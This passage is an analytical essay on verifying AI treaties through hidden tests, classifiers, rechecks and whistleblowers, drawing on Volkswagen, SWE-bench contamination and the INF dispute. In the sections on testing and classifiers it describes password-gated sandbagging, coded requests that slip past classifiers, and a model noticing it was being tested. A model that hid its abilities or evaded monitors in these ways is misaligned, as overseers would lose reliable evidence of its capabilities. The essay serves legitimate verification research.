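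Nothing about the road test was secret. The researchers used commercial instruments, and the limit was public. They exposed the problem because Volkswagen had prepared for one set of conditions and they tried others. But car B stayed within the limit on flat highway with the cruise control at 120 km/h, so a regulator who had made that the new fixed test would have passed it again.

High readings on the road did not prove fraud either. California's regulator, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's supervisors offered explanations and repairs while hiding the software. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were involved and that the criminal penalty was $2.8 billion.

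A week after the notice, the EPA told all manufacturers by letter to expect tests beyond the standard cycles, under conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use" (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter did not specify the tests. "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are," the EPA's Chris Grundler told reporters, according to Good Morning America. Another official promised spot checks on privately owned and rental cars, according to Popular Science's *EPA Has 'Long List' Of Questions About New VW Software*.

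This was closer to a hidden draw than a secret method, though Grundler made it sound like the latter. The letter relied on an existing public regulation that let the EPA test any car under normal driving conditions. Manufacturers therefore knew the range from which the tests would come, and lacked only the particular route or sequence of speeds. Honest manufacturers don't need those details, because their cars have to be clean in all normal driving anyway. If a car can't detect when it is being tested, a dishonest manufacturer can prepare for the whole range only by building a clean car.

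The EPA could have used that power earlier. Critics had called the agency's testing predictable and outdated, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2015).

### Coding problems that the models had already seen

Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but an AI model can memorise a test without its developer intending it. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include the test. Researchers call this *contamination*.

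SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems taken from issues reported in 12 public software projects. The model reads the issue report and the code and writes a fix, and automatic tests hidden from the model check whether it works. The fixes that human programmers wrote are also public, so the answers are hidden only while the model is being tested.

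*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that OpenAI would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three other models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so once when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

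GPT-5 had the answers, so it could have revealed them in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The experiment shows that contamination happened, but not how many points it added to any score.

Some of the evidence came from mistakes in the test. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several required the code to use a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning included the missing name and the software version that introduced it. Models sometimes also recognise that they are being tested, and the same reasoning included the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

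An inspector could plant such problems. A model that produces an arbitrary name it could not have worked out has almost certainly seen the answer. This would catch careless developers, but a careful state could train its model to get the planted problems wrong.

OpenAI found the flaws because its engineers could read the problems, and at least six engineers reviewed each problem. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. A test that nobody outside the inspectorate can read may well have as many flaws, and they will last longer. Under a treaty, this would be unfair, because a state could fail over a faulty question and have no way to challenge it. The inspector can reduce the problem by publishing each set of questions once it is no longer in use.

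### How quickly a fixed list wears out

A list of questions easily meets the size requirement for an acceptable secret. How easy it is to replace depends on how the inspector gets new questions.

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 private questions and draws 100 of them at random for each test. The state runs the model on its own computers, so it sees the questions as they arrive and trains the model to handle them. The model still gives forbidden help on 5% of questions it has not seen.

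| Earlier tests | Share of the list the state has seen | Chance that the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 65% | About 17% |
| 22 | 90% | About 61% |
| 44 | 99% | About 95% |

The inspector could instead use each question only once. Every test would then be as good as the first, but the list would run out after ten tests. A fixed list used this way is like a printed sheet of one-time passwords, which is secure until the passwords run out.

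The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles for AI models, divides its puzzles partly for this reason. It publishes some for practice and scores commercial models on a set it calls semi-private, because each puzzle must pass through the company's servers. A further, fully private set is kept for contests where entries run on computers without internet access. The companies promise not to keep what they see, and most of them probably have little to gain by breaking that promise, much less than a state hiding a weapons programme would have.

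The inspector won't run out of unused questions if it can make new ones faster than it uses them. It can then publish the procedure for making them and hide only the latest batch, which it can replace after a leak, like a cryptographic key.

Publishing the procedure lets the state train its model on as many practice questions as it likes. This is harmless if the procedure covers the whole range of behaviour the agreement is meant to control. A model that refuses every kind of weapons request the procedure can produce has really changed, just as a car with low emissions in all normal driving is a clean car. A narrow procedure gives much less protection. If it changes only the names and numbers in ten templates, the state in effect has to prepare for only ten questions, no matter how many the inspector generates.

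Good questions about dangerous subjects are hard to produce automatically. OpenAI says that having experts write tasks privately is resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. For a treaty, the expense looks small. If each question cost $2,000 to write and check, 500 new ones would cost $1 million, whereas a state might spend billions on a forbidden project. Finding enough trustworthy experts is probably harder than paying them, because anyone who writes questions can leak them.

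If a model passes one year and fails the next on new questions, the state can also claim that the second batch was unfair because it was harder. The inspector could include some old questions to compare the two batches, but the state may have seen those. Publishing both batches afterwards would at least let outsiders judge the claim.

### Asking the questions on someone else's computer

The inspector wants to hide its test questions from the state, which wants to keep its model's weights secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test under Confidential Computing, with code that both sides have approved, so that neither can copy the other's material. The chip would also hash the model and sign the result. The inspector could compare this hash with one from the model in daily use to tell whether the state had brought a different model to the test. Scher and Thiergart add that developers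 often change a model between outside testing and release, so an agreement might have to limit such changes.

But if the state can extract the questions from the chip, each test uses up part of the list, as in the table.

Scher and Thiergart also imagine an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides build and trust, with direct access to the weights. Nobody has built one that two rival states would trust. Such a bot might write its own questions inside the data centre and delete them afterwards, so that no human on either side would have a list to leak.

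If a model is on sale, inspectors can also repeat their questions through the public service and check whether the answers match. They could pose as ordinary customers, much as the EPA planned to take cars from rental fleets. This won't work for a model that only a defence ministry uses.

Hiding the questions doesn't help if the model can recognise a test without having seen them. Under some agreements, a state would want its model to look less able than it is. It could train the model to answer questions about weapons badly unless the request begins with a password. Inspectors who don't know the password would then get poor answers, even to new questions. As in the steering wheel example, the setting reveals the test, whatever its content.

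Inspectors can test a model more effectively if they have more access to it. Scher and Thiergart point out that an effective test may require inspectors to examine a model's internals or train it a little further, and extra training may bring out an ability that the state has taught the model to hide. They warn that for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out everything the model can do.

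### A classifier that the monitored country cannot read

An agreement might also require a continuous check on what people use a model for. Scher and Thiergart discuss *input/output classifiers*, programs similar to content filters that read each request and answer and flag forbidden subjects. They raise the option of hiding the classifier's workings from the monitored country, which would then have it running beside its own models without knowing what it looks for.

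Keeping the classifier secret prevents the country from practising against it. With its own copy, the country could reword a forbidden request in private until no flag appeared. If each wording had a 10% chance of avoiding a flag, 22 attempts would give the country a 90% chance of finding one that worked. Without a copy, it would have to experiment on the live system, and would set off nine flags on average before its first success. Secrecy could also protect the inspector's knowledge, since a program that recognises a new route to a weapon may help someone who reads it find one.

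The monitored country would be taking a large risk, because its officials, companies and scientists would all use these models, and a program it could not read would have access to everything they typed. A country that insists on reading every message from a seismometer is unlikely to accept that. With a billion requests a day, even a single yes-or-no flag for each would send 125 megabytes out of the country daily. The inspector could claim that the flag meant "weapons" when the program was really marking every request that mentioned a certain submarine.

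Ordinary errors would also cause trouble. If the classifier wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, it would produce a million false alarms a day. The country could not show that they were false without knowing the rule, and the inspectors would have to read a million private exchanges to check.

The two sides could make the reports open and keep only the rules hidden. For example, the classifier might send one readable message a week, saying whether the number of flags had passed an agreed level. This limits how much information leaves the country but not its subject, since a single yes or no can still answer a question the inspector secretly chose. The inspector would also need a right to investigate further, because the message alone would tell it too little to act on.

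The secrecy could also be temporary. The inspector gives the country a hash of the classifier before installing it, replaces the classifier after six months, and then hands over the old one. The country can check that the hash matches and run the old classifier on its stored records to see which ones it flagged. If the submarine is among them, the country can denounce the inspector and leave the agreement. This would discourage spying without preventing it. It also makes the classifier more like a key, though a poor one, because a new classifier trained on similar examples is likely to miss many of the same wordings.

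Keeping the classifier's workings secret may, however, achieve very little against a determined state. A state that controls a model can train it to understand a private code, in which a question about baking bread stands for a question about nerve gas. The classifier would then receive only text that looks like recipes, and the state could evade it without knowing how it works. To prevent this, the inspector has to make sure that the state runs only the approved weights, including on machines that the classifier doesn't monitor. Scher and Thiergart likewise require inspectors to know of every running copy of the model, and consider it most promising to keep the weights in a few closely monitored places.

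Scher and Thiergart also suggest having a jointly trusted data centre recheck the declared results of a classifier on some of the requests. The classifier could then be open, and the inspector would hide only which stored requests it would recheck. Its experts could read those requests in full, so they might catch a wording that fooled the classifier. Suppose a forbidden project makes 10,000 of the billion requests each day and the inspector draws 10,000 at random. The chance of drawing at least one of the project's requests is about 10% on any day and 95% over a month. But a month of checks would mean reading 300,000 private conversations, and the country may object to that nearly as strongly as to the hidden classifier.

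## What a hidden layer adds to an open one, and what it costs

An inspector can use both the hidden classifier and the random recheck. Similarly, the NSA made SKIPJACK strong enough to remain secure if published, then classified it anyway.

The argument for combining open and hidden checks has three premises:

1. The open checks are sufficient by themselves, on the assumptions that their designers state.
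2. Hidden checks may catch violations that the open ones miss.
3. The inspector claims no assurance from the hidden checks, so nobody is relying on them if they fail.

Each of these premises is harder to satisfy in practice than it looks. If they all held, a hidden check could help the inspector and would leave them no worse off if it turned out to be useless.

### An open check and a hidden one

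Suppose that an open check detects a violation with probability 0.5 and a hidden check detects it with probability 0.6. If they miss independently, both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so together they detect 80% of violations. The state gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If it expects detection with probability $d$, its average gain from cheating is

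$$2(1-d)-d=2-3d ,$$

which is positive as long as $d$ is below two thirds.

| What the state knows | Detection it expects | What it does | Real chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hidden check | 50% | Cheats | 80% |
| That the hidden check exists | 80% | Complies | – |
| How to evade the hidden check | 50% | Cheats | 50% |

A state may also merely suspect that a hidden check exists. If it assigns this a probability of $\pi$, it expects to be detected with probability $0.5+0.3\pi$. That exceeds two thirds, which is enough to deter it, when $\pi$ is above 5/9 (about 56%).

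The open check in this example is not sufficient by itself, because a state that has learned to evade the hidden one will cheat. If the inspector improved the open check to 70%, it would deter all three states in the table, and the hidden check would matter only for a state that wants the violation more. If success is worth 3 to a state instead of 2, cheating is worthwhile until expected detection reaches 75%. A hidden check deters best in cases like this, where the open check alone falls just short. The two together have an 88% chance of detecting the violation, so a state that thinks there is a 28% chance that the hidden check is in use will be deterred.

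The 80% figure assumes that the two checks miss violations independently. If the hidden check also catches everything the open one catches, the pair detects only 60%. Something like this could happen with AI chips, since a state that moves its forbidden work to an unknown building escapes both the power meters and the network taps.

A hidden check also uses money that could improve the open one. If the same budget could raise the open check's detection rate from 50% to 70%, the inspector would catch fewer unsuspecting cheats than with the hidden check, but would deter a state that knows all the inspection methods.

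A hidden check can damage an open one. Suppose the inspector hides a sensor inside equipment the host has approved, and the host expels the inspectors if it finds the sensor. The combined detection rate is then 80% times the chance that the host finds nothing. If the host has a 37.5% chance of finding the sensor, the rate falls back to 50%, and the inspector gains nothing. The controversy over American eavesdropping through UNSCOM shows that suspicion can do similar harm. Hidden checks should therefore be kept out of the equipment and teams that the host has agreed to admit.

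A hidden check that finds nothing is some evidence of compliance. If an inspector starts with a 10% suspicion of a violation and the check catches 60% of violations, a clean result should lower the suspicion to about 4%. But if there is an even chance that the state has learned to evade the check, the suspicion should fall only to about 7%, and the inspector usually has little idea what that chance is. The inspector can reasonably feel somewhat safer in private, but claiming assurance from the check is dangerous in negotiations. An official who knows about it may give up open inspections because of it, and the legislators who vote on the treaty can't examine the 60% figure.

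### Detection and deterrence

An inspector who mainly wants to catch a violation should keep the existence of the hidden check secret, because the state in the table that doesn't suspect it cheats and is probably caught. If the inspector wants to prevent violations, the state should be allowed to suspect that the check exists.

Whether to announce the hidden check depends on how easily the state could then defeat it. Suppose the state has a chance $e$ of learning to evade the check once it is announced. The state complies if it fails to learn this, and otherwise it cheats and escapes the open check half the time, so the chance of an undetected violation is $e/2$. Under concealment the chance is 20%, so announcing prevents more undetected violations when $e$ is below 40%. Detected violations usually do harm too. If they do half as much harm as undetected ones, announcing is better for any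 $e$ below 80%.

The inspector could also say that it has hidden checks without describing them. This tells the state less than a description would, but it is also less convincing, because an inspector with no hidden checks would want to make the same claim. A record of past surprises makes the claim more believable, and the inspector could add to that record by publishing an old technique once it has a better one.

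American and Soviet negotiators left room for such suspicions when they wrote "national technical means" into their treaties. SIPRI notes that none of those treaties defines the term. The United States considered some of its systems too sensitive to discuss, and if a list had omitted them, the treaties might not have protected them from interference. Each side could therefore expect the other to have sensors it had not heard of.

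The vagueness also led to disputes about which systems the treaties protected. SIPRI thinks official secrecy about satellites eventually stopped being useful and hurt public confidence in arms control. It suggests that President Carter might have released satellite photographs to help win ratification of the SALT II treaty if people inside the intelligence agencies had not resisted.

### Evidence that the accuser will not show

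In the worked example, the hidden check adds 30 percentage points of detection, all from cases the open check missed. In these cases, the inspector's only evidence is what it wants to keep secret. If other governments punish the state in only half of them, because they doubt the accusation or can't defend a penalty in public, the total chance of punishment is 65%. That is slightly below the two thirds needed to deter cheating, so even a state that knows about both checks and can't evade either expects to gain by cheating.

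The United States faced this problem for years with a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but it let a party test a missile over such distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to fly the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each series alone could pass for legal testing, so the violation was clear only to someone who could show that both used the same missile.

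That was probably what American officials least wanted to explain. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the proof required advanced methods, such as intercepting the missile's telemetry, and that protecting those methods probably explains the earlier silence. The details came out slowly, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records:

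| Date | What the United States disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Its concerns about the tests | Congress |
| May 2013 | Its concerns about the tests | Russia |
| January 2014 | Its concerns about the tests | NATO allies |
| July 2014 | A finding that Russia had broken the treaty, with no evidence and no name for the missile | The public |
| By 2017 | Test coordinates, company names and the designation of the launcher's chassis | Russia |
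| Late 2017 | The name 9M729 | The public |
| 30 November 2018 | How the two series of tests fitted together | The public |

By the last of these dates, President Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019. Nearly three weeks later, the State Department published a report with more background on the missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*.

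Protecting sources does not explain the whole delay. Russia began the tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, testified that the United States did not know until later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. Some members of Congress said the Obama administration kept quiet to avoid trouble for New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010.

### How Russia and the allies responded

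According to Coats, Russia denied everything for five years, made counter-accusations, and kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. It acknowledged the missile only after the Americans published its name. Iraq had done much the same with UNSCOM, admitting whatever the inspectors could already prove.

Russia then said that the missile existed but could not fly far enough to break the treaty. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Russia also accused the United States of inventing the charge to gain technical insight into Russian missiles. An honest state might also have asked for the evidence and resented the questions, so an outsider could not tell from Russia's behaviour whether it had broken the treaty.

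Allied governments saw more than the public did. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* (Eckel, 2018) cites a *Der Spiegel* report that American officials had shared raw intelligence with them, including satellite imagery of a flight. Dutch ministers told their parliament that the Netherlands could independently confirm that Russia had developed the missile and was introducing it. This was stronger evidence than another endorsement of the American finding, because it apparently rested on the Dutch government's own sources.

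On 4 December 2018, NATO foreign ministers said the allies had concluded that the 9M729 violated the treaty. They disagreed on how to respond. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* reports that allies led by Germany pressed Washington to give diplomacy one last chance before withdrawing.

In January 2019, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press. American and NATO officials stayed away. A cruise missile's range depends on its fuel, weight and flight path, so nobody could have determined the range by looking at a canister. The two sides therefore had no open check that could replace the secret evidence. The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, Russia refused, and the treaty lapsed.

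Public evidence appeared when Russia began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes fragments marked 9M729 from an attack on the village of Lapaiivka, more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. A Ukrainian military source said the missile had flown over 1,200 kilometres. In February 2026, Reuters published images of further fragments. Two outside experts thought these strongly indicated the 9M729, but Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken.

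If Russia launched the Lapaiivka missile from its own territory, the missile flew farther than the treaty's limit. This doesn't prove that the version Russia tested before 2015 could fly that far, because Russia could have improved the missile by 2025. Still, it makes the American accusation considerably more believable, eleven years after the United States first published it.

Earlier disclosure probably would not have saved the treaty, since Russia kept denying the violation after most of the details were public. The secrecy mainly hurt people outside government, who had to judge an accusation and then a withdrawal without seeing the evidence for either.

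### A newer accusation

On 6 February 2026, an American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used *decoupling*, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. According to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), an outside expert who reviewed public seismic data found no sign of an explosion. The State Department promised more information.

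The United States released some details eleven days later. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75, which the United States said was almost certainly an explosion. The head of seismology at NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the ratios of the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor deny a test. The test-ban organisation, which runs the station, said it could not establish the cause with confidence from the data.

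The rest of the American case is still secret. *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test* (Cohen and Atwood, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say further evidence links the test to a new generation of Chinese weapons. China calls the accusation entirely unfounded and says the United States wants an excuse to resume its own tests.

An outsider who can't see the evidence has to judge the accuser instead. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that China tested, and an 80% chance that the United States would accuse China if it had. If there is also a 2% chance that the United States would accuse China when it hadn't tested, an accusation should raise the person's estimate that China tested from 10% to about 82%. If that chance is 20%, the estimate should rise only to about 31%.

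The American record supports both figures. The 9M729 fragments count in its favour, but in 2003 the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. The motive China alleges is also plausible, since in October 2025 Trump had ordered the military to resume nuclear testing, citing other countries' programmes as the reason.

The two governments have since been discussing the issue privately, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 6 October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for visits to each other's nuclear sites. Visits might not settle what happened in 2020, but they could give both sides some jointly gathered evidence.

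### Passing secrets to an inspectorate

A government can also give its evidence to an international body and let that body investigate. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors are better placed to check them because other states accept their visits as legitimate.

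The government must trust the inspectorate to keep its secrets. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. They find that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. This is encouraging, but that number depends on what governments suspect as well as on what cheats build. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives influence to the states with the most intelligence, because they choose what to share.

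A tip handled this way has to lead to evidence the inspectorate can show. If satellite intelligence sends inspectors to a building and their swipe samples contain enriched uranium, they can publish the swipe results without mentioning the satellite intelligence.

### Whistleblowers and spies in AI verification

Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers for verifying AI agreements depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Unlike the monitoring hardware, these could provide some assurance with little preparation. An early agreement might therefore rely heavily on them, before any open technical check is sufficient by itself.

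Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to be effective, and point out that both can test claims about models, development practices and chip production. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because accomplices may stay loyal.

Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden project and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a year. The chance of at least one report is about 92%. With 50 people, it is 22%. A state will try to lower this chance by picking staff it trusts and telling most of them very little. An engineer who keeps a cluster running may not know whether the state declared the work. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, a project may also need fewer people, leaving fewer who could report it.

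Most of a whistleblower programme should be open. Staff can't use a reporting channel they have never heard of, and they can't recognise a violation unless someone tells them what their state has promised and declared. Only the identity of those who report needs to stay hidden. Openness also deters violations, because managers know that every extra accomplice might report them. A state that keeps its team small for this reason will probably make slower progress, even if nobody ever reports.

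National intelligence is less suited to openness. Agencies could look for violations without needing a treaty, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking. But Baker and colleagues consider this layer more adversarial, and the disputes over the 9M729 and the alleged Chinese test show how little outsiders can check. Intelligence may matter most for hidden data centres, because Scher and Thiergart think these could be difficult to detect.

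#### False accusations

People who report violations sometimes accuse honest projects, because they make mistakes, hold grudges or work for a rival. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI projects break an agreement. As before, an open check catches 50% of the violators, and a hidden source, such as a whistleblower, reports 60% of the violators. Suppose also that the open check wrongly flags 1% of honest projects and the hidden source wrongly flags 2%, and that whether one flags a project doesn't affect whether the other does.

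| The inspector accuses when | Violators accused | Honest projects accused |
|---|---|---|
| The open check raises an alarm | 5 | About 10 |
| The hidden source reports a violation | 6 | About 20 |
| Either happens | 8 | About 30 |
| Both happen | 3 | About 0.2 |

Accusing on either signal catches 80% of violators, as in the original example, but nearly four in five accusations are false. Requiring both signals makes almost every accusation correct but misses 70% of violators. An inspector can do better by treating a report as a reason to investigate further, for example by rerunning far more of a project's work than usual, and then basing any accusation on what the rerun shows.

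Accusing only on evidence the inspectorate can show would also limit the damage from planted reports. A state could send a false whistleblower, wait for the accusation, and then disprove it in public to discredit the next one. Under this rule, the inspectorate would lose only some time and an inspection.

#### Protecting the source

A whistleblower in a secret project takes a much greater risk than one in an ordinary company. Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state, and propose programmes that are narrow in scope and do not publicise individual reports. A narrow scope helps because a channel that accepts any secret looks like a way to recruit foreign spies, and few governments would agree to it.

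A confidential channel doesn't protect a source if the contents of the report identify them. If only twelve people knew the date of a training run, an inspector who mentions the date has reduced the list of suspects to twelve. To protect the source, the inspector may have to wait or find the same fact another way, while the violation continues.

Random inspections can help hide the fact that an informant prompted another inspection. Suppose that inspectors visit 10 of 200 data centres each year, chosen at random, and one more because of a tip. The manager of that data centre knows that it had only a 5% chance of a random visit, and will wonder who informed the inspectors. If they made 100 random visits a year, the chance would be 50%, and the manager would have much less reason to look for an informant.
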